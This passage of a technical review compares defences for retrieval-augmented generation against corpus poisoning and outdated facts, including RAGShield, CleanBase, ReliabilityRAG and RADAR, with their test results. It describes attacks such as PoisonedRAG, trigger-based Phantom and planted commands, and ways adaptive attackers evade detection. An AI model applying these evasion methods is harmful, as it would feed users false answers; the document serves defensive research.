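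When a document arrives, the program picks out dollar amounts and percentages. It stores each one with the thing it measures, a qualifier and a unit, so a figure might go under "standard deduction, single filer, dollars". It then looks up the same item in other sources:

- If at least two other sources have the item and more than 80% of them agree with the new figure, the figure passes.
- If none of them agrees, the program marks the figure as suspicious. Partial agreement makes it disputed.
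- If only one other source has the item, a different figure there is enough to mark the new one as suspicious.

The system withholds a passage with a suspicious or disputed figure and gives the language model one with the majority figure instead.

In Patil's worked example, three sources list $15,000 and a new document lists $15,500. The system blocks the new document because none of the three sources matches it. But it would also block the real update to $15,750 for the same reason, and users would go on receiving $15,000.

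A second check compares changes with a calendar of official announcements. It expects new IRS figures in October or November, so it would also have flagged the change made by the July 2025 law. Patil intends a person to review changes that fall outside the calendar, and that reviewer could catch the mistake by looking beyond the corpus. But Patil's test of the complete system lists $15,000 as the correct deduction, a figure the law had replaced the year before.

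To test RAGShield on real documents, Patil took 2,742 passages from five IRS publications and made 430 false changes to their figures, some as small as one dollar. RAGShield caught all 430, while a check based on embeddings missed 82%. This is a strong result, but of the 199 distinct items in the publications, Patil altered only the 86 that appeared in at least two passages. If an insider edits the only passage that contains a figure, RAGShield has no other source to compare it with.

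Some of those 86 items may also have fewer independent sources than were counted. Patil defines independent sources as separate publication channels, such as an agency's own guidance and the government's official gazette. In the test, though, two sections of one publication could count as two sources, even though one employee with access to that publication could change both.

The test of false alarms is much weaker. Patil ran the system on 100 general passages from NQ and it flagged none, but those passages contained no government figures to check. Tax documents are harder. The program extracted 2,205 figures from the IRS passages and filed them under the 199 items, about 11 per item, and the item labels don't include the year. Last year's deduction, this year's deduction and a made-up amount in a worked example could all share a label and appear to contradict each other.

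Patil also tested the program against an attacker who knew how it worked. The altered figure got through in 43 of 139 attempts, each time because the program did not recognise it as a number.

However, the comparison depends on uncorrupted sources. In a separate test with three sources per item, RAGShield detected 83% of false figures with either none or one of the three corrupted, 88% with two corrupted and 46% with all three. Patil explains that the slight rise at two may not be an improvement, because the system may detect the disagreement but treat the corrupted figure as correct and flag the true one.

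### What the model already knows

A language model learned many facts in training, so the owner could ask it which of two passages is right. Its answer can depend on whether it is asked before or after it reads them. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly without any documents. When given one outdated document per question, it abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right.

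Much of this may come from the prompt, which in their main tests told models to follow the document over what they already knew. In a test of two smaller models on about 50 questions each, outdated documents overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's without that instruction. With it, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. An owner who wants the model's own answer should therefore ask the question before showing it either passage.

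Even then, the model is least reliable on the conflicts that most need an outside judge. Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models on medical advice that had changed. All did very well on changes several years old, but on recent ones accuracy fell to 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The recent questions may also have been harder in other ways. Newer models will have those changes in their training data but will lack later ones. A model used as the judge could therefore delete the updates the corpus exists to supply. It also can't determine from its training data which version of a company's private policy is in force.

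### SparseCL's cleaning experiment

Xu and colleagues tested a full cleaning run in their 2024 paper on SparseCL, which finds contradictions by combining cosine similarity with the sparsity of embedding differences. They avoided having to decide which side to remove by giving the cleaner a true passage for each group of conflicting passages.

They started with the passages of HotpotQA and MS MARCO and selected a subset to corrupt. For HotpotQA, it contained every passage that answers a test question, plus 11,000 others from the training and development questions. The MS MARCO subset was similar. From each collection they made three corpora:

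1. For the initial corpus, they replaced each selected passage with three paraphrases by GPT-4.
2. For the corrupted corpus, they added three contradictions of each selected passage, also by GPT-4.
3. For the cleaned corpus, they took one true paraphrase of each selected passage as the reference, ranked the other passages by how strongly they seemed to contradict it, and deleted the top three.

The cosine scores came from the standard GTE model, without further training, and the sparsity scores came from the models they had already trained to find contradictions. They kept the earlier weighting between the two scores, although they note that the best weighting for cleaning may be different. They then searched each corpus with the original test questions.

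| Measure | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG@10, initial corpus | 0.676 | 0.435 |
| NDCG@10, corrupted corpus | 0.567 | 0.381 |
| NDCG@10, cleaned corpus | 0.652 | 0.414 |
| Corruption figure before cleaning | 0.443 | 0.413 |
| Corruption figure after cleaning | 0.020 | 0.040 |

The share of the loss that cleaning recovered is the gain from cleaning divided by the damage from corruption:

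HotpotQA: (0.652 − 0.567) / (0.676 − 0.567) = 0.085 / 0.109 = 78%

MS MARCO: (0.414 − 0.381) / (0.435 − 0.381) = 0.033 / 0.054 = 61%

The corruption figure is harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues describe it in two incompatible ways. They call it the fraction of the ten returned passages that are contradictions, but also Recall@10, which would be the share of a question's contradictions that appear among those ten. For an MS MARCO question with one answer passage, and therefore three contradictions, 0.413 would mean that about four of the ten passages were false under the first description. If the figure is recall, about 1.2 of the three contradictions appeared, so about one result in eight was false.

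On either reading, the figure fell by 95% on HotpotQA and 90% on MS MARCO, yet retrieval recovered only 78% and 61% of its loss. If nearly all the contradictions had disappeared from the results, something else was keeping the scores down. Most likely, the cleaner also deleted some true paraphrases, so retrieval could no longer find them. This is a guess, because the published results don't include a count of valid passages deleted.

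### Conditions that made the cleaning easier

The cleaner deleted three passages for each reference because the researchers had planted three. A real owner doesn't know the number, and it differs from fact to fact. Even a perfect ranking would then make mistakes:

| Contradictions in the corpus | False passages deleted | Valid passages deleted | False passages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
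| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The same rule would delete up to 33,000 valid passages for 11,000 references in a corpus with no contradictions. If the owner deletes only the passages that a model confirms as contradictions, the number of deletions depends on the evidence, although the model's errors will still cause some valid passages to be deleted.

The contradictions were also unusually easy for SparseCL to find, because GPT-4 wrote them from the same instructions as the contradictions in SparseCL's training data. RAGShield's tests suggest that altering a single number barely changes an ordinary embedding, and nobody seems to have tested whether SparseCL's training fixes this.

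Xu and colleagues did not compare their cleaner with a simpler one in this experiment. Plain cosine search tends to rank true paraphrases first, so under the same rule it would probably have deleted the two other true paraphrases of each reference and only one of the three contradictions. A cleaner that checked every candidate with a language model would have been a stronger baseline. The experiment also measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the cleaning would have prevented.

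The biggest advantage was having a true passage for every corrupted fact. An owner with that much trusted text could almost ignore the rest of the corpus and answer questions from the trusted passages alone. In practice, trusted text covers only some subjects. A company might have a reliable current policy on holidays but no reliable account of its products' history. It can use the policy to find and remove old drafts and altered copies, but it can't use the procedure on product history because it has no trusted text to start from.

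## Finding planted passages by their likeness to each other

A contradiction search finds nothing if only planted passages cover a subject. Suppose a company's files contain nothing about who designed its first product, and somebody plants five passages that credit a rival. The five agree, so the search finds no conflict. A rule that accepts the version with the most sources would accept the planted one.

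But their agreement can also reveal them, because the embeddings of passages written to match one question and support one answer tend to lie unusually close together. *GuardRAG* reports that in 896 of 900 cases, covering three attacks on three question sets, the planted passages lay closer to each other than to the honest passages retrieved with them.

CleanBase, which Jin and colleagues published in May 2026, searches a whole corpus for groups of passages that resemble each other before anyone asks a question. It doesn't need trusted passages, a list of targeted questions or access to the language model. It doesn't check whether a passage is true, so it can't find most natural contradictions, such as a single outdated page.

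### How CleanBase finds a group

CleanBase first computes an embedding for every passage. It then links two passages if either is among the other's k nearest by cosine similarity, and stores that similarity with the link. Jin and colleagues set k to 10. On NQ, this nearest-neighbour graph has at most 26.8 million links, compared with 3.6 trillion possible pairs.

A link means little by itself, because every passage has ten nearest neighbours, however distant they are. The second step therefore discards ordinary links. The program takes a random half of the links and computes their mean similarity μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the similarities spread around the mean. It then keeps only links above the cut-off

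τ = μ + 2.5σ

If the similarities followed a bell curve, about 0.6% of the links would remain.

In the third step, the program looks for cliques, which are groups of at least three passages that all link to one another. It flags every passage in a clique, and the owner removes them from the corpus.

For a small example, suppose the links in a large corpus have a mean similarity of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The cut-off is 0.70 + 2.5 × 0.06, or 0.85. Six of the passages concern "What Child Is This?" and related subjects. N1, N2 and N3 are planted and credit the carol to Newton. D correctly names Dix, G describes the carol's tune, and H is about Victorian carols in general. These are the links between them:

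| Link | Similarity | Above 0.85? |
|---|---|---|
| N1–N2 | 0.93 | Yes |
| N1–N3 | 0.91 | Yes |
| N2–N3 | 0.88 | Yes |
| N1–D | 0.87 | Yes |
| D–G | 0.86 | Yes |
| N2–D | 0.83 | No |
| N3–D | 0.81 | No |
| D–H | 0.74 | No |
| G–H | 0.72 | No |

N1, N2 and N3 are still linked to one another, so CleanBase removes all three. D is still linked to N1 and G, but N1 and G are not linked to each other, so CleanBase keeps D.

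Small changes in similarity would alter this result. If N2 and D had a similarity of 0.86, N1, N2 and D would also form a group, and CleanBase would delete the true passage along with the planted ones. If N2 and N3 had a similarity of only 0.84, no group of three would form, and CleanBase would keep all the planted passages.

The cut-off also depends on the corpus. In an archive full of near-identical reports, honest passages are already very similar to each other. If the similarity scores had a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.07, the cut-off would be 1.025. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so CleanBase would flag nothing, even if someone had planted passages. An owner should check the cut-off before trusting a clean result.

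### What the error bounds depend on

Jin and colleagues derive upper bounds on both error rates for a stricter version of CleanBase that links two passages only if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbors.

The bound on false positives depends mainly on how often two passages that were not planted for the same question are similar enough to pass the cut-off. It also rises with the number of planted passages and the size of the corpus, because a passage in a larger corpus has more others it could resemble by accident.

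The bound rises with the size of the corpus. For a corpus as large as NQ, it falls below 100% only if fewer than about 1.7 in a million unrelated pairs clear the cut-off. Jin and colleagues mention a chance below 1%, but a chance near 1% would put the bound far above 100%, which rules nothing out. The true chance may be low enough, since the cut-off comes from nearest neighbours, which are much more alike than random pairs.

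The derivation also treats the similarities as independent, but two passages that are both very close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Groups of three honest passages will therefore form more often than the formula predicts. For both reasons, the measured false positive rates are more informative than the bound.

The bound on false negatives depends on how often two passages planted for the same question are similar enough to clear the cut-off. A group of three needs three links, so the formula cubes this probability. If 90% of such pairs clear the cut-off, CleanBase should miss at most 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the planted passages. If only 70% do, the bound rises to 66%. The actual rate can be much lower, because five planted passages can form a group of three in several ways. The bound also accounts for legitimate passages displacing planted ones from each other's ten nearest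 neighbours. It varies between attacks because the attacker decides how similar the planted passages are.

### Tests on six corpora

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six collections, ranging from the small SciFact to FEVER, a set of 5.4 million documents for checking facts against Wikipedia. They tried nine attacks, five of which put explicit commands to the language model in the planted passages. The other four were specific to RAG: the black-box and white-box versions of PoisonedRAG; GASLITEing, which can cover several questions at once; and Phantom, which takes effect when a trigger phrase appears in the question.

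On average, CleanBase flagged just under 2% of the valid passages. Under the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, the rate ranged from 0.1% on SciFact to 4.0% on HotpotQA. On NQ it was 1.8%, or about 48,000 passages, but removing them barely changed the answers to ordinary questions.

The next table gives the share of planted passages that CleanBase missed in the two PoisonedRAG attacks, and the attack success rate before and after cleaning. A language model judged whether each reply matched the attacker's answer.

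| Corpus | Black-box: missed | Black-box: success | White-box: missed | White-box: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 9.6% | 88% → 12% | 72.6% | 91% → 73% |
| HotpotQA | 1.0% | 97% → 6% | 23.8% | 94% → 28% |
| FiQA (finance) | 4.4% | 45% → 13% | 38.2% | 52% → 25% |
| ArguAna | 6.0% | 10% → 6% | 0.2% | 14% → 6% |
| SciFact | 0.0% | 48% → 7% | 4.4% | 62% → 15% |
| FEVER | 13.0% | 28% → 6% | 66.0% | 37% → 30% |
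| Average | 5.7% | 52.7% → 8.3% | 34.2% | 58.3% → 29.5% |

CleanBase works well against the black-box attack. On HotpotQA, it cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 6%, and planted passages may account for little of that 6%, since a model can give the same wrong answer without them. Against the simplest command attack, CleanBase left no planted passages among those retrieved on any corpus, yet the model still gave the attacker's answer to between 3% and 12% of the questions.

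The white-box attack does better because it uses the retriever's parameters to fit each passage to the question separately, and nothing in the attack makes the passages resemble one another. CleanBase missed 34.2% of these passages on average, but the rate varied widely across datasets. On NQ, it missed nearly three quarters of them, and the attack still succeeded on 73% of the questions.

Averaged over all nine attacks and six corpora, attack success fell from about 70% to 9%. This average somewhat overstates how well CleanBase defends against false facts, because five of the nine attacks use commands, and CleanBase caught almost all of those passages.

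### Detectors that judge each passage alone

Jin and colleagues compared CleanBase with two detectors that check one passage at a time. One of them, Meta's PromptGuard, classifies a text as harmless, an injection or a jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's safety rules). Jin and colleagues counted both injections and jailbreaks as malicious.

*DataSentinel* uses a model's tendency to follow commands to detect passages that contain them. It tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the passage. If the passage contains a command, the model may follow it and fail to repeat the key. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be especially easy to mislead, so that it would react to even a well-disguised command. Against existing attacks, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of the contaminated texts in their tests and raised almost no false alarms.

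The results on the six corpora were very different:

| Average result | CleanBase | PromptGuard | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid passages flagged | 1.9% | 27.9% | 0.4% |
| Missed: five command attacks | 0.6% | 0.0% | 35.0% |
| Missed: black-box PoisonedRAG | 5.7% | 35.6% | 98.4% |
| Missed: white-box PoisonedRAG | 34.2% | 44.8% | 97.2% |
| Missed: GASLITEing | 0.0% | 3.8% | 52.0% |
| Missed: Phantom | 16.5% | 29.4% | 99.2% |

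DataSentinel fails on PoisonedRAG because the planted passages contain no commands. A passage stating that Newton wrote a carol doesn't stop the model from repeating the key as usual. After cleaning with DataSentinel, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52.0% of the questions, compared with 52.7% without any defence. The DataSentinel paper acknowledges that the method works less well when the attacker wants the model to perform its normal task but give a wrong result, which is what a planted false fact does. More surprisingly, DataSentinel also missed about a third of the passages with explicit commands. Many of those commands concerned only one target question, which DataSentinel does not include in its test, so they may not have affected the model's output.

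PromptGuard's high false positive rate may partly reflect how Jin and colleagues read its labels. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard labelled even "hello!" as an injection. After consultation with PromptGuard's developers, *PromptShield* counted only the jailbreak label. Doing the same here would presumably have produced fewer false alarms too.

How often PromptGuard flags valid passages also depends on the type of text. It flagged 57.5% of them in HotpotQA but only 0.3% in SciFact. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, also counted both labels and found that the same version flagged 5.8% of ordinary software notes, business emails and web pages. Its successor of the same size flagged only 0.1%, so the 27.9% average is a poor guide to how often a current detector would flag valid text.

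The newer version is still hard to recommend for this job. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, it caught 69% of the planted commands in one of Liu's benchmarks and 10% in another. Those benchmarks cover only commands, so they don't test whether it can detect a false fact written as ordinary prose.

CleanBase is also the fastest of the three methods. It took 1 minute on FiQA's 57,638 documents, compared with 13 minutes for PromptGuard and 614 minutes for DataSentinel. At that pace, DataSentinel would take about 20 days on NQ. A single-passage detector can still help detect commands, particularly when an attacker plants only one passage and CleanBase has no group to find.

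### What happens when the settings change

CleanBase is useless without its pruning step. When Jin and colleagues skipped it and searched for groups in the full nearest-neighbour graph, they flagged 99.5% of the valid passages in NQ and 99.7% in FiQA, because nearly every passage has two neighbours that are also neighbours of each other. Separating planted groups from ordinary ones therefore depends mostly on the pruning cut-off.

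The nearest-neighbour step, which limits each passage's links to its nearest neighbours, is also necessary. Without it, the NQ graph linked every pair of passages whose similarity was above a cut-off and still had 2.34 billion links, too many to search for groups in a reasonable time. On FiQA the search finished, but it flagged about a quarter of the valid passages.

The choice of embedding model has a large effect on how many planted passages CleanBase misses. The main tests used Contriever-msmarco, a version of the Contriever model trained further on MS MARCO. These are the results of three models against black-box PoisonedRAG:

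| Embedding model | NQ: valid flagged | NQ: planted missed | FiQA: valid flagged | FiQA: planted missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-msmarco | 1.8% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Contriever | 2.6% | 41.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| ANCE | 0.6% | 92.6% | 0.3% | 25.8% |

With ANCE, CleanBase missed almost all the planted passages on NQ while flagging fewer valid ones, so a low false positive rate does not show that the cleaner works. Replacing cosine similarity with the plain dot product raised the share of planted passages CleanBase missed on NQ from 9.6% to 91.4%, probably because the dot product also depends on the lengths of the embeddings.

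Linking each passage to more neighbours catches more planted passages but flags more valid ones, and raising the cut-off does the reverse. Jin and colleagues examined both effects only on FiQA with black-box PoisonedRAG, and they considered that trade-off when choosing k = 10 and the cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations. Another corpus or embedding model may need different values. An owner can check by planting groups of passages, some with very varied wording, in a copy of the corpus and counting how many CleanBase catches.

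### How much of the likeness comes from the test

The tests may exaggerate how alike planted passages are. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that all five passages planted for a given question in the standard PoisonedRAG test share a sentence. This makes them more alike than false passages on one subject need to be.

When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the shared sentence from the NQ passages, a filter that looks for near-duplicates went from catching 32% of the planted passages to catching 1%. Two filters that run when a question is asked and look for looser groups, one of them TrustRAG's clustering, were affected much less. The share of planted passages removed fell from 99.6% to 98.0% for one and from 88.4% to 83.0% for the other. Kumar and Sahaym point out that the test's designers also chose to plant five similar passages per question, and deleting one sentence doesn't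 change that.

They did not test CleanBase. Like the near-duplicate filter, it depends on a high cut-off, but it adapts that cut-off to the corpus. Its results without the shared sentence could therefore fall anywhere between those of the two kinds of filter.

Genuine passages also form groups, since those about the same person or event are often as alike as planted ones. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, built a question-time filter that scores how tightly the retrieved passages cluster around a question. Across seven embedding models, the score separated attacked questions from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The filter scores only five passages at a time, whereas CleanBase can compare a group with the rest of the corpus, which probably makes planted groups easier to detect. But a corpus with many standard forms,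 reprinted stories or versions of one policy will contain genuine groups that no cut-off can reliably separate from planted ones.

### Attackers who adapt

CleanBase cannot detect one or two planted passages, because it requires a group of three. When Jin and colleagues planted only one or two passages per question on FiQA, cleaning did not lower attack success. The corpus owner could have CleanBase flag pairs as well, but it would then flag any two legitimate passages that are nearly identical. Contradiction search also misses a single planted passage on a subject the corpus doesn't otherwise cover, because there is no true passage for it to contradict.

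An attacker can also plant five passages that are less alike. Jin and colleagues tested two such attackers. The black-box one knew how CleanBase works but not its settings. The white-box one knew everything, including the embedding models of the retriever and the cleaner. These are the averages over the six corpora:

| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passages missed | 20.3% | 96.1% |
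| Success of the original attack, no defence | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| Success of the adapted attack, no defence | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Success of the adapted attack, with CleanBase | 20.0% | 37.3% |

(The 48.8% for the original white-box attack differs from the 58.3% in the earlier table, apparently because it comes from a separate run.)

On NQ, HotpotQA and FEVER, CleanBase missed every passage from the white-box attacker. This is geometrically possible because two passages that each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a question can have a similarity as low as 0.28 with each other.

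Jin and colleagues reply that avoiding detection weakens the attack, because fewer passages, or less similar ones, mislead the model less often. They compare the success rate of the original white-box attack without a defence (48.8%) with that of the adapted attack against CleanBase (37.3%), a fall of 11.5 points. But the attacker's own changes account for 10.1 of those points, and removing the flagged passages for only 1.4. On HotpotQA, the adapted attack succeeded on 77% of the questions with or without CleanBase. On NQ, it succeeded on 60% without CleanBase and 57% with it.

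If attackers adapt because they risk detection, the defence still deserves some credit for the 10.1-point drop in their success rate. However, the adapted attack keeps about four fifths of the original success rate, and its passages are almost safe from removal. Adapting doesn't always lower the success rate, either. On FEVER, the adapted attack did slightly better than the original even without a defence (20% compared with 17%).

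The reply is more convincing for the black-box attacker. CleanBase cut the success rate of that adapted attack from 46.8% to 20.0%, but the results were again uneven. On NQ, it missed 41% of the planted passages, and the attack still succeeded on 52% of the questions.

Planting fewer passages also lowers the attacker's success rate. On FiQA, going from five passages to two lowered the success of black-box PoisonedRAG from 42% to 29% with no defence. Li and colleagues kept the question and the honest evidence the same, and found that the attack succeeded 48% of the time when the model read one planted passage and 58% when it read three. Dahal and Xiong's results on HotpotQA suggest a larger loss, since the attacker's answer appeared over a third less often with one planted passage than with five. By these figures, an attacker who stays below CleanBase's minimum group size loses between a sixth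 and somewhat more than a third of the success rate.

An owner could make it harder for an attacker to adapt by keeping the cleaner's embedding model secret, since the white-box attacker used that model to make the passages look unrelated. The retriever and the cleaner shared one model in these tests, so the results don't show how much secrecy would help. The secret model would also have to be good at finding planted groups, and two of the three models that Jin and colleagues tried on NQ were not. Running CleanBase with two models and flagging whatever either one finds might help, but it would also produce more false positives.

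Attackers can also spread their passages over time. If someone plants two passages in January and a third in June, a single cleaning in spring would miss them because the group isn't complete until June. An owner who keeps adding documents should therefore look up the nearest neighbours of each new one and check whether they form a group with it.

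## Filtering the retrieved passages at question time

A filter that runs after retrieval covers live web pages and documents added since the last cleaning. It also has only the retrieved passages to compare. Five passages form 10 pairs and 20 form 190, so a pairwise comparison that is far too slow for a whole corpus may be fast enough here.

A question-time filter can also use the question. An offline cleaner has to look for a conflict anywhere in two passages, but the filter can determine the answer each passage gives and compare only the answers. If someone asks who wrote "What Child Is This?", the filter only has to detect that one passage gives Dix as the answer and another gives Newton.

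However, the filter can check only the passages the retriever returned, and attackers write planted passages so that the retriever will return them. Most of the methods below look for agreement among the retrieved passages, so they work only if planted passages are in the minority.

### Keeping the largest group that agrees

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, designed a filter for AI search engines. It works in five steps:

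1. The language model answers the question from each passage separately. The filter drops any passage that doesn't contain an answer.
2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more, the filter draws a line between the two passages.
3. The filter looks for the largest set of passages with no line between any two of them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. With 20 passages, a computer can try all of the roughly one million possible sets in milliseconds.
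4. If several sets are equally large, the filter takes the one with the higher-ranked passages, because an attacker will find it harder to get a page to the top of the search results than to the bottom.
5. The model reads the chosen passages together and writes the final answer.

Shen and colleagues illustrate this with five passages, two of them planted. Passages 1, 2 and 3 tie with passages 1, 2 and 5 for the largest set, and the filter chooses the first set because passage 3 ranks above passage 5. With the carol question, this could happen if passages 1 to 3 named Dix, passages 4 and 5 named Newton, and the NLI model missed that passage 5 contradicts passages 1 and 2. The line between passages 3 and 5 would still keep those two out of the same set, and the filter would correctly choose the set with passage 3 because of its higher rank.

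The ranking can also break a tie in favor of planted passages, because the rule first compares the best-ranked member of each set. If passages 1 and 4 are planted, passages 2 and 3 are true and passage 5 gives no answer, the rule picks the planted pair because it includes passage 1.

In the main tests, Shen and colleagues replaced one of ten retrieved passages with a planted one. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini answered correctly when that passage made a false claim. They used 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, and 500 from NQ.

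| Question set | Filter | No attack | False passage at rank 1 | False passage at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | None | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| NQ | None | 66.6% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| NQ | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 64.2% | 65.8% |

The filter costs almost nothing when there is no attack, and it recovers most of the loss when there is one.

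Some of this protection doesn't come from detecting contradictions. Shen and colleagues reversed the NLI model's verdicts at random to test how much the filter depends on them. When they reversed half, the lines between passages carried no information. With a planted command at rank 10, the small model Mistral-7B still answered 51% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 60% with the normal filter and 12% with no filter. With the command at rank 1, it answered 55% correctly with the random filter, 68% with the normal filter and 49% with no filter. The random filter probably helped more at rank 10 largely because it still prefers higher-ranked passages, which helps to exclude a planted passage at the bottom of the list but not one at the top.

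Shen and colleagues also tried an attack in which the planted passage leads to an answer that names both the true and the false option. The NLI model rarely treats "Dix or Newton" as contradicting "Dix". When the planted passage ranked first of 50 retrieved passages, it got into the chosen set for 72% of the questions, up from 61%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the language model usually picked the true option when other passages supported it. They didn't test passages that look harmless when the language model reads them alone and mislead it only when it reads them with others.

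### How small the minority must be

Suppose passages 1 and 2 are true and name Dix, while passages 3, 4 and 5 are planted and name Newton. With a perfect NLI model, the filter would draw only six lines, one between each true passage and each planted one. The largest set with no lines between its passages is 3, 4 and 5, so the filter would still remove both true passages.

The user would then be worse off than without a filter. In Zou and colleagues' tests on NQ, the attack succeeded 84% of the time when three of the five passages were planted, and 100% of the time when all five were.

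Shen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If the NLI model makes no mistakes, the true passages agree with each other, and fewer than half of the passages are planted, the filter keeps exactly the true ones. The second guarantee allows the NLI model to make mistakes but requires that at most one passage in five be planted. The probability that the filter keeps only true passages then approaches 1 as the number of passages grows.

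The second guarantee also requires the NLI model to have low error rates. For 20 passages, four of them planted, under one permitted choice of the proof's constants, the model must report a false contradiction in fewer than 1.6% of true pairs and miss fewer than about 25% of real contradictions. The proof treats these errors as independent, but an NLI model that misses the conflict between "Newton" and one true answer will probably miss it for similar answers too.

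The proof gives no exact probability for 20 passages, so Shen and colleagues simulated 5,000 random sets of lines for each setting. They assumed that the NLI model wrongly flagged 5% of true pairs as contradictory and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. Planted passages almost never entered the largest set until about three of 10 passages, or seven of 20, were planted.

These limits apply only to passages that contain an answer. When Shen and colleagues searched Google for their test questions, the true answer appeared word for word in 26% of the results for RealtimeQA, 31% for NQ and 19% for TriviaQA. Ten results for a TriviaQA question would therefore include about two with the true answer, and two planted passages, only a fifth of the ten, could match them in number.

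This gap also weakens a guarantee for longer lists. With 50 passages, there are too many sets to try, so the filter draws 20 random pairs of passages, favouring higher ranks, and compares the answers from the pairs. The passage at rank 1 has about a 10% chance of being picked in each draw. Shen and colleagues calculate that the method should then succeed at least 97.9% of the time if the comparison of answers is reliable. In a test on RealtimeQA, however, a planted passage at rank 1 got into the final set for 61% of the questions. They note that a planted passage gains weight once the filter has dropped irrelevant ones.

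To test several planted passages at once, irrelevant passages were first replaced with rewritten versions of relevant ones. With four of ten passages planted, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly. RobustRAG, an earlier method that answers from each passage separately and then combines keywords from the answers, got about 26% right. An ordinary search would return fewer passages supporting the correct answer than this test provided.

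The majority can also be wrong without an attack. If four of five retrieved pages still gave the old US standard deduction, the filter would remove the one with the new figure.

### Support and contradiction as a minimum cut

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, also start with a separate answer from each passage, but they score how strongly the answers support or contradict each other instead of drawing lines. They then choose which passages to keep by minimising a total cost:

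E(y) = Σᵢ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σᵢ<ⱼ Mᵢⱼ|yᵢ − yⱼ|

Here yᵢ is 1 if the filter keeps passage i and 0 if it removes it. Sᵢ is the penalty for removing the passage, Fᵢ is the penalty for keeping it, and Mᵢⱼ is the penalty for separating two passages whose answers support each other.

These costs depend on each passage's centrality vᵢ, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a passage agrees with others that are themselves central. For a passage at rank i out of k,

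Sᵢ = vᵢ · exp(−i/k)

so removing a central, high-ranked passage is expensive. Fᵢ is the average contradiction between the passage and the others, with central passages counting for more.

Suppose passages A and B name Dix and rank first and second, while N names Newton and ranks third. Let the support score be 0.9 between A and B and 0.05 between N and either of them. N contradicts both with a score of 0.9. The centralities are then 1 for A and B and 0 for N, which gives these costs:

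| Passages kept | Cost |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 |
| A, B and N | 0.90 |
| None | 1.23 |
| A only | 1.46 |
| N only | 2.23 |

The filter keeps A and B. It doesn't have to list every combination, because the problem is equivalent to finding a minimum cut in a network. The network has one terminal for "keep" and one for "remove". Links of different strengths connect the terminals to the passages, and connect passages that support each other. The minimum cut is the set of links with the lowest total strength whose removal separates the two terminals. Standard algorithms find it quickly even for 50 passages.

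The solution is exact only in the sense that no other choice has a lower penalty. If A were the only true passage and two planted ones supported each other, A's centrality would be 0. Even if A ranked first, the only penalty for removing it would come from its weak links to the planted passages.

With one false passage at rank 1 among 50, RADAR lowered attack success on RealtimeQA from 53% to 7%, while ReliabilityRAG lowered it to 19%. With ten passages, the two were close, at 11% and 14%. ReliabilityRAG did better on TriviaQA when the false passage was at rank 25. The attack succeeded 8% of the time against ReliabilityRAG and 17% against RADAR, perhaps because ReliabilityRAG's random draws seldom include a passage that far down.

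Chen and colleagues also tested two planted commands among ten passages, without first adding relevant text. With the commands at ranks 1 and 2, the attack succeeded 30% of the time against RADAR and 32% against ReliabilityRAG, compared with 11% and 15% for a single command at rank 1.

### Remembering the previous answer

RADAR is also meant for questions whose answers change. It keeps its previous answer and adds it to the network as if it were another passage. The strength of that answer's link to "keep" depends on how well the old passages supported it (π) and how well the new ones do (L):

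S_old = πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

If the old passages supported an answer with an average score of 0.8 and the new ones support it with 0.3, the link has a strength of 0.63. With new support of only 0.1, the strength falls to 0.31. A similar formula uses contradiction scores for the link to "remove". A few disagreeing new passages therefore don't displace the old answer immediately, but broad disagreement can.

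Chen and colleagues tested this on 500 questions with search results from different years. When the top-ranked of 50 passages was false, RADAR answered 64% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded 18% of the time. ReliabilityRAG, which also received all the earlier passages, answered 54% correctly, and the attack succeeded 28% of the time. Without an attack, RADAR answered 74% correctly with its memory and 54% without it. The memory may not account for the whole difference, because the version with memory also writes its final answer from the short answers instead of the full passages.

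The memory can also preserve mistakes. For one football question, only one page in the 2016 results was informative. A planted passage outranked it, the filter removed the correct page, and the system repeated its outdated answer. If an attack succeeds once, the false answer presumably enters the memory and helps the attacker in the next round.

RADAR also failed in a case where planted passages were not the majority. Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, but many pages described the winners unclearly, and the model extracted only Ressa's name from some of them. Because these incomplete answers supported each other, RADAR kept them and discarded the complete one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that RADAR depends on true evidence forming the dominant group.

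### Using what the model already knows

A filter can avoid the minority assumption if it has evidence from outside the retrieved passages. TrustRAG, a defence from 2025, uses the language model's own knowledge as that evidence. It first clusters the passages' embeddings and removes suspicious groups, then has the model resolve the remaining conflicts by comparing the passages with that knowledge.

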